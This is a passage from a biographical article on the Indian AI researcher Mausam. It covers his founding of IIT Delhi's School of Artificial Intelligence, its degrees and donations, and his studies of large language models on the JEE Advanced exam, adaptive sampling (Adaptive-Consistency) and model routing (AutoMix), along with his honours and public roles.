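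They also found that a network trained with rules scored 83.8 when 10% of its training text was labelled, slightly more than the 82.8 it scored when all of the text was labelled. They suspected errors in the labels, which broke the hierarchy's rules more than 634,000 times.

The gains on this task came more from the rules than from how they were weighted. An earlier method by Diligenti and others, which gives all the rules one fixed weight, did about equally well once Nandwani and colleagues had found the best value. But finding that value took a long search, and the results varied greatly with the weight chosen. The new method found suitable weights during training, and their average was the best fixed weight for the older method. Someone still has to supply the rules, and Nandwani and colleagues named learning them automatically as a next step. A year later, Mausam's group built penalties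 into OpenIE6 that similarly trained a network toward what a good answer should look like.

Funding for the research came from several sources, the kind of mix Mausam had described to Jayadevan. Mausam's share came from Google, Bloomberg and the online pharmacy 1mg, and he and Singla also had government fellowships and awards from IBM. IIT Delhi provided the computers.

### The School of Artificial Intelligence

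On 2 September 2020 IIT Delhi announced a School of Artificial Intelligence (ScAI), the institute's sixth school, with Mausam as its founding head. IIT Delhi's director, V. Ramgopal Rao, said in the announcement that India ranked fifth in the world for AI companies and AI jobs but lagged in the number of AI researchers and the quality and quantity of their work (IIT Delhi, 2020). He also thought that existing degrees were too broad for students to learn any branch of AI in depth.

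More than fifty IIT Delhi professors already worked on some aspect of AI, but they were spread across the institute. The school would bring them together and give companies and government departments one place to go for help. IIT Delhi also hoped that a visible group with its own name would help it recruit professors and students.

The school was to have three kinds of faculty. Core faculty would mainly research AI or its applications and would be responsible for developing the school. Joint faculty would divide their time between the school and an existing department. Adjunct faculty would work full-time in another department or in industry, but would take part in research and perhaps teach an elective course. Mausam said that the school expected to hire at least 20 core faculty within ten years.

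Mausam described the school's first six months in *The School of Artificial Intelligence (ScAI)*, an interview by Srivastava (2022). IIT Delhi's page is dated November 2022, but the interview took place in early 2021, since he says the school opened the previous September. The PhD programme had begun, and the school had advertised for core faculty and was receiving applications. About 15 professors from several departments wanted joint positions. Mausam planned regular meetings for the faculty to work out research plans together.

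Five themes had emerged from the first meetings:

- **Healthcare:** predicting diseases from symptoms, reading medical scans automatically and designing wearable robots.
- **Industry 4.0:** using data from factories to detect faults and run processes more efficiently.
- **Multilingual AI:** translation, and chatbots that work in several languages.
- **Physically grounded AI:** robots that carry out tasks more reliably and communicate with people.
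- **Materials:** finding, for example, a glass composition that has a desired property.

Mausam presented the themes as existing strengths of the professors who had joined. Later in his headship, IIT Delhi's *Yardi School of Artificial Intelligence*, a brochure with a message from him, added many more, from weather prediction to cybersecurity. It listed 48 supporting professors from 13 departments, made up of 15 joint faculty, including Mausam and Singla, and 33 "associate" faculty, who also belonged to other departments. Four adjuncts came from IBM, Google, Microsoft and the Indian Institute of Science. The school had quickly gained the support of existing professors, but the brochure lists no core faculty, so the effort to hire its own had apparently produced few results yet.

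### Degrees

The PhD programme accepted students from any background who knew the fundamentals, including the self-taught. Mausam said in the Analytics India Magazine article *IIT Delhi To Launch M.Tech in Machine Intelligence & Data Science* that 90% of the PhD students had joined in the previous semester, presumably meaning that nine in ten of those offered places accepted. He considered this exceptional for a new school, since students usually prefer established programmes.

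The school's second degree was a Master of Technology (MTech) in Machine Intelligence and Data Science. In early 2021, Mausam hoped to start it that July if the institute approved. The Senate, which makes IIT Delhi's main academic decisions, approved the degree, but by October the planned start was July 2022 (Parthiban, 2021, *IIT Delhi School of Artificial Intelligence to start new MTech programme*). The first students began in July 2022.

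Companies were to sponsor the MTech students, who would work on industry problems under two advisers, an IIT Delhi professor and a researcher from the company. The courses covered the mathematics behind AI, core methods such as deep learning, and applications such as language processing. The school also introduced a research master's degree while Mausam was its head.

### Donations and the new name

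The school's first donation was 2 crore (20 million) rupees from Arun Duggal, a former IIT Delhi student. Google also gave seed funding. In the Srivastava interview, Mausam said that he and his colleagues were contacting more alumni and looking for a sponsor to name the school after.

Anant Yardi graduated from IIT Delhi in 1968 and founded Yardi Systems, an American company that makes software for the property business. In November 2021 he pledged $10 million, about 75 crore rupees, to the institute (Kaushik, 2021, *IIT Delhi alumnus Anant Yardi to gift USD 10 million to institute*). The school became the Yardi School of Artificial Intelligence.

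According to The Hindu's *IIT Delhi alumnus gifts $10 million to alma mater*, Rao called it the largest alumni gift since the institute began asking alumni for money. For comparison, ThePrint's *US-based software entrepreneur Anant Yardi donates $10 million to alma mater* put all alumni donations over the previous three financial years at 109 crore rupees. IIT Delhi's alumni office later wrote that the money was used to set up the school, but the school was already 14 months old at the time of the gift.

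The donations paid for fellowships, conference travel, publication fees and research grants within the school. Mausam had described professors seeking money for such costs separately, and they could now get help with some of them from one place. He led the fundraising and explained what the school needed. The published accounts don't show who persuaded Yardi to give.

The Indian government gave an even larger sum. The school had submitted a proposal for an AI supercomputer in early 2021, and the government's National Supercomputing Mission granted 120 crore rupees for it. The planned machine had 50 linked computers with eight graphics processors each, 400 in all. The school was still building it when the brochure came out.

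### The school since 2023

Mausam's term as head ended in September 2023. The present head is Chetan Arora, a computer vision researcher who was one of the school's 15 joint faculty under Mausam. Gupta (2026), in *IIT Delhi appoints new physics dept head, deans amid protests*, reported that Arora's term would run from 1 September 2026 to 31 August 2028. Gupta does not say whom Arora replaced, so it is unclear from her article who led the school for the three years after Mausam.

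In March 2026 Yardi pledged another 75 crore rupees, bringing his total to 150 crore. IIT Delhi (2026) said a significant portion would go to the school and the rest to campus construction, beginning with housing and an academic building, but it did not specify the exact split.

The degrees that began under Mausam have continued. By summer 2025 the school was admitting MTech students to a funded full-time programme, and it invited PhD applications for the 2026–27 academic year. IIT Delhi's Abu Dhabi campus announced that it would offer the same MTech in 2026, along with a PhD in computer science and AI. Through the school, professors also teach a course for people working in industry.

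Hiring core faculty remains a priority for donors. Rajiv Khemani, who studied computer science at IIT Delhi and now runs an American technology company, has committed $500,000 to the school. According to IIT Delhi's *Rajiv Khemani Chair for School of AI*, the money will fund a professorship to attract new faculty under 45, five fellowships for young faculty, and other expenses.

In its March 2026 announcement, IIT Delhi counted more than 40 professors from several departments at the school, close to the brochure's 48. It did not say how many students or core faculty the school had, so the total is little help in judging progress towards the 20 core faculty that Mausam had hoped to see by 2030.

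## Language models, honours and present roles, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT was released in November 2022, ten months before Mausam's term as head of the school ended. His curriculum vitae lists five talks between October 2023 and June 2024 titled "My Experiments with Large Language Models", an echo of the title of Gandhi's autobiography.

### GPT-4 and the IIT entrance exam

One of these experiments used the Joint Entrance Examination (JEE) Advanced, which decides admission to the IITs. Mausam had come 11th among about 150,000 candidates in the 1997 IIT entrance exam. For *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023) collected 515 questions from the 2016 to 2023 papers: 236 in mathematics, 156 in chemistry and 123 in physics. They left out questions with diagrams, about 40% of the total.

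Some questions have one right option, some have several, and the rest ask for a number. Where several options are right, an incomplete answer earns a quarter of a point for each right option, but one wrong option brings the score to zero. The table gives the percentage of available points for several methods:

| Method | Chemistry | Mathematics | Physics | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 10.8 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.5 |
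| GPT-3.5 | 22.8 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4 | 42.3 | 21.2 | 35.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 46.8 | 28.0 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| The same, then correcting itself | 48.7 | 23.4 | 35.2 | 33.9 |
| Step by step, vote over eight answers | 46.3 | 30.8 | 44.9 | 38.9 |

Arora and colleagues read 100 of GPT-4's step-by-step solutions. It got 27 answers right, but only 20 of those had sound reasoning. In 34 solutions the first mistake was a missing concept, in 30 it was an error in algebra or arithmetic, and in 15 GPT-4 had the right concept but turned it into the wrong equation. A calculator did not help, because most of the algebra and arithmetic errors were in rearranging symbols.

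Asking GPT-4 to check its work did not help either. Of the 80 flawed solutions, it found nothing wrong with 46 and repaired only two.

The real exam also deducts marks for wrong answers, so a candidate has to decide when to leave a question blank. On a question with one right option out of four, a right answer earns 3 marks and a wrong one loses 1. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected gain from answering is

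$$3p-(1-p)=4p-1,$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is above 1/4. The likeliest of four options always has at least that chance, so a candidate never loses on average by choosing it.

Candidates need more caution on questions with several right options. They get 4 marks for the complete set, 1 for each right option in an incomplete set, and −2 if any option they mark is wrong. Suppose a candidate is certain that A is right and that C and D are wrong, and thinks B has a probability $p$ of being right. Marking both A and B earns $4p-2(1-p)=6p-2$ marks on average, and marking A alone earns $p+4(1-p)=4-3p$. Adding B is worthwhile only if $p$ is above 2/3.

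GPT-4 could not work this out from a description of the rules. When Arora and colleagues included the marking scheme in the question, GPT-4's total on the multiple-choice questions fell from 308 to 198 out of 1,074. They then made the decision outside the model, taking eight answers to each question and using the share that included an option as GPT-4's confidence in it. Tuning on the 2016 to 2021 exam papers gave a cut-off of 0.75 for questions with several right options, close to the 2/3 in the example. On the multiple-choice questions from 2022 and 2023, the method raised the total only from 69 to 72 marks.

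With this method, GPT-4 earned 49 of the 229 marks available for the text questions in the 2023 exam. At the same rate, it would have scored 77 out of 360 on the full paper, enough for the top 20% of candidates (about 70 marks) but not the top 10% (about 97). This estimate assumes that the questions with diagrams were no harder for GPT-4 than the others.

Two years later, the best models scored about as well as the top students. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, tested several models on the 2025 exam, including one of its own. According to Outlook Business, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, averaging 336.2 marks out of 360, while the top student scored 332. Claude Opus 4 scored 314.4. NDTV reported that in an informal test by a student at IIT Kharagpur, OpenAI's o3 scored 327 without web searches or coding tools.

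Smaller models also do well. In the tests for *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for reasoning in science and mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 96.8% of the 2025 JEE Advanced questions correctly, GPT-5 Mini 93.7% and Aryabhata 2 itself 86.5%. Mathematics, GPT-4's worst subject in 2023, was the best subject for seven of the eight models. Some of the models may have been trained on the 2025 questions, but that cannot explain much of the improvement, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, also answered 96.3% of the questions correctly on the 2026 JEE Main, the easier exam that candidates take first.

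### When to stop asking

Taking a vote over several answers had given GPT-4 its best score, but it cost eight times as much as a single answer. Many researchers were taking 40 answers to every question, however easy. In *Let's Sample Step by Step*, Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023) proposed Adaptive-Consistency, which stops collecting answers once the result of the vote is clear. Mausam had worked on the same problem a decade earlier, with answers from paid online workers.

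Pranjal Aggarwal was Mausam's master's student. Aman Madaan had written his master's thesis under Mausam's joint supervision in 2015 and was now at Carnegie Mellon University.

After each new answer, the program counts the votes for the most common answer, $v_1$, and the runner-up, $v_2$. It then calculates the probability that the leader really is the more likely of the two, treating every possible split between them as equally likely beforehand:

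$$P=\frac{(v_1+v_2+1)!}{v_1!\,v_2!}\int_{1/2}^{1}p^{v_1}(1-p)^{v_2}\,dp$$

The program stops when $P$ exceeds 0.95. If all the answers agree, the formula reduces to $1-(1/2)^{v_1+1}$. Three matching answers give 0.938 and a fourth gives 0.969, so the program stops after four answers instead of 40. If one of the early answers is different, the leading answer needs six votes to one. A tie at four votes each gives 0.5, so the program requests more answers.

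Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule on 17 sets of problems in mathematics, common sense, symbolic reasoning and programming. The averages for each model were:

| Model | Answers per question, fixed | Answers per question, adaptive | Accuracy, fixed (%) | Accuracy, adaptive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40 | 10.0 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| Vicuna-13B | 40 | 21.7 | 54.0 | 54.1 |
| Code-davinci-002 | 104.1 | 49.4 | 69.7 | 69.8 |

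Code-davinci-002 has higher averages because its tests included programming problems, for which the usual method takes up to 1,000 answers. Vicuna, the least accurate of the three models, saved the least, probably because its answers disagreed more often. The rule measures agreement, not correctness, so if a model keeps making the same mistake, the program will stop early with the wrong answer, though taking all 40 answers would usually lead to the same mistake.

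### When to ask a larger model

Another way to save money is to give easy questions to a small, cheap model. In *AutoMix*, Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023) designed a program to identify which questions need a larger one. Part of the work began while Madaan was an intern at Google, where several of the 13 authors worked.

The small model first answers a question about a passage. The program then asks the same model several times whether the answer fits the passage, and uses the share of "correct" verdicts as a measure of confidence. In one example, the passage says that the Chinese emperor Shen Nong first drank tea in about 2737 BC. Llama 2 13B, a small model from Meta, gave the year as 1990, then rejected this answer when asked to check it against the passage.

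These checks are unreliable, as the exam experiment had shown. AutoMix therefore treats the choice of model as a POMDP, as TurKontrol had done with crowdsourcing. The hidden state is how well each model would do on the question, and the small model's confidence is an imperfect clue to it. The program estimates from past questions, as few as 50, how confidence relates to performance. It then aims for the highest value of

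$$R=P-\lambda C,$$

where $P$ is the quality of the answers, $C$ is their cost and $\lambda$ is set by how much the user cares about cost.

A simpler program would use the larger model whenever confidence in the small model's answer fell below a fixed level, which would waste money on questions that neither model can answer. Suppose the larger model is right whenever the small one is, and using it carries a penalty of 0.35. On one question, the small model has a 0.4 chance of being right, and there is a 0.5 chance that only the larger model is right. Using the larger model is worthwhile because it raises the chance of a right answer by 0.5, more than the penalty. On another question, which is probably too hard for both models, these chances are 0.2 and 0.3. The gain of 0.3 is less than the penalty, so the program should keep the small model's answer, even though it is less likely to be right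 than its answer to the first question.

In tests with five models and five sets of questions, Aggarwal and colleagues found that AutoMix more than halved the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Every question came with a passage or conversation that the small model could check its answer against. The exam questions in the earlier experiment had no such text, so the method might work less well on them.

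### Language models with other programs

Mausam also combines LLMs with older symbolic methods. An LLM can translate a problem from ordinary language into formal rules, and a conventional program called a solver can then search for an answer that satisfies all of them. To plan an exam timetable, for example, the LLM might write the rule that no student can sit two exams at once, and the solver would find the times. Combining the two makes sense because a solver cannot process an informal request and an LLM may break a rule partway through a long search.

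With Chinmay Mittal, Krishna Kartik and Parag Singla, Mausam wrote FCoReBench, first released in 2024 as PuzzleBench, to test LLMs on combinatorial problems, in which the number of possible answers grows very quickly with the size of the problem. LRPlan (2025) uses several models together to make plans that must meet both stated and unstated requirements. It combines ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. STARQA (2025) is a set of questions that require complex database analysis.

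Mausam has worked for several years on answering questions from databases, often with Indrajit Bhattacharya. A recurring problem in their papers is how a program can recognise that a database does not contain the answer. In October 2025 he gave a keynote titled "Traditional AI/ML meets LLMs for Reasoning & Knowledge Tasks" at a conference in Bangalore. On his homepage, he lists symbolic AI with LLMs first among the subjects for which he wants new doctoral students.

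### Materials and medicine

Mausam told AIhub that he chooses some projects by starting from a weakness in existing AI methods, and others by finding collaborators who know a different field. His work on materials science with N. M. Anoop Krishnan is of the second kind. In 2022, they and their students released MatSciBERT, a language model for materials research papers. Much of the useful information in such papers is in tables, so in 2023 they published DiSCoMaT, which extracts the compositions of materials from those tables. They also wrote MaScQA, a set of questions about materials for testing LLMs. The CSAuthors bibliography *Mausam* dates MatSKRAFT, a larger system for extracting information from tables, to September 2025.

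His main medical project is on coeliac disease, in which gluten triggers damage to the lining of the small intestine. He works with doctors at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS) in New Delhi, including the pathologist Prasenjit Das and the gastroenterologist Govind Makharia. Pathologists assess the damage by examining a small tissue sample under a microscope, and Mausam and his colleagues have written programs for two parts of this examination. DeGPR (2023) detects and counts different types of cells, and MeasureNet (2024) identifies the disease from measurements of the tissue.

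The project began in 2019 with a grant of one million rupees from IIT Delhi and AIIMS. The Indian Council of Medical Research later funded work on software that would grade the samples and explain its conclusions.

### Posts and honours

Since 2023 Mausam has coordinated IIT Delhi's Wipro Center of Excellence on Generative AI. Wipro, an Indian technology services company, is providing 11.8 crore rupees (about $1.4 million) over the five years to 2028. Mausam led a project there on choosing treatments to suit individual patients. From July 2024 to July 2025 he was a visiting researcher in language processing at the financial data company Bloomberg in New York.

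He remains a professor in IIT Delhi's computer science department, where the Indian researcher database Vidwan still listed him in September 2026. He is now associate faculty at the school he used to head, and has been an affiliate professor at the University of Washington since 2021. He wrote on his homepage that about 40,000 students a year took his introductory AI course on NPTEL, a public online platform for Indian university courses.

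IIT Delhi gave him the Jai Gupta Chair in February 2019, a fellowship that supports his research and helped pay for the entrance exam study. AAAI elected him a Fellow in 2024 for his work on language processing, planning and human computation (which includes crowdsourcing) and for his leadership in AI. He said he was the first Fellow based in India, but AIhub did not say whether it had checked this. The Indian National Academy of Engineering also elected him a Fellow in 2024, in computer engineering and information technology.

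As a Fellow, Mausam can take part in a programme in which students have lunch with senior researchers at the AAAI conference. He told AIhub that he wanted to use these lunches to talk about failure. He said undergraduates are used to questions with one right answer at the back of the book, so when research goes badly they may think they are the only ones struggling.

### Conferences and peer review

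Much of his service to the field has involved peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication. He was programme co-chair of the ICAPS planning conference in 2017 and, with Kevin Leyton-Brown, of the AAAI conference in 2021. Programme chairs choose the papers. A large conference receives thousands, and each needs reviewers who know the subject, have no personal connection to the authors and are not already overloaded. Leyton-Brown and Mausam studied how to assign reviewers with five colleagues, and published "Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences" in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2024. Two of the five, Yatin Nandwani and Dinesh Raghu, completed their doctorates under Mausam that year.

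Since 2022 he has been an editor-in-chief of ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the main natural language processing conferences. Authors submit a paper there for review and can then send it to a conference with its reviews. He has been an associate editor of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* since 2015, and was an elected member of AAAI's executive council from 2016 to 2019.

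### Public discussion

In September 2014 Mausam defended AI in a debate on Indian television about whether it threatened humanity. Four years later he joined a panel on AI and inclusive growth at the NITI Lecture, held by the Indian government's policy think tank. The audience included Prime Minister Narendra Modi, ministers, senior civil servants and the heads of state-owned companies.

He has since appeared regularly on the Indian parliament's television channels, in Hindi and English. In 2019 and 2020 he discussed the regulation and responsible use of AI on Rajya Sabha TV, the upper house's channel. He appeared on its successor, Sansad TV, three times in 2023, first in a February programme about ChatGPT, and again in September 2025.

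In the AIhub interview, Mausam said China became a leader in AI because neural networks "brought a reset where legacy was not relevant". Research groups everywhere had to learn the new methods at the same time, and he said China gained the most because it already had the infrastructure but not a strong research tradition. He also recalled that in the early 2000s almost nobody thought about the ethics of AI, and people usually laughed at anyone who suggested it might become very powerful.
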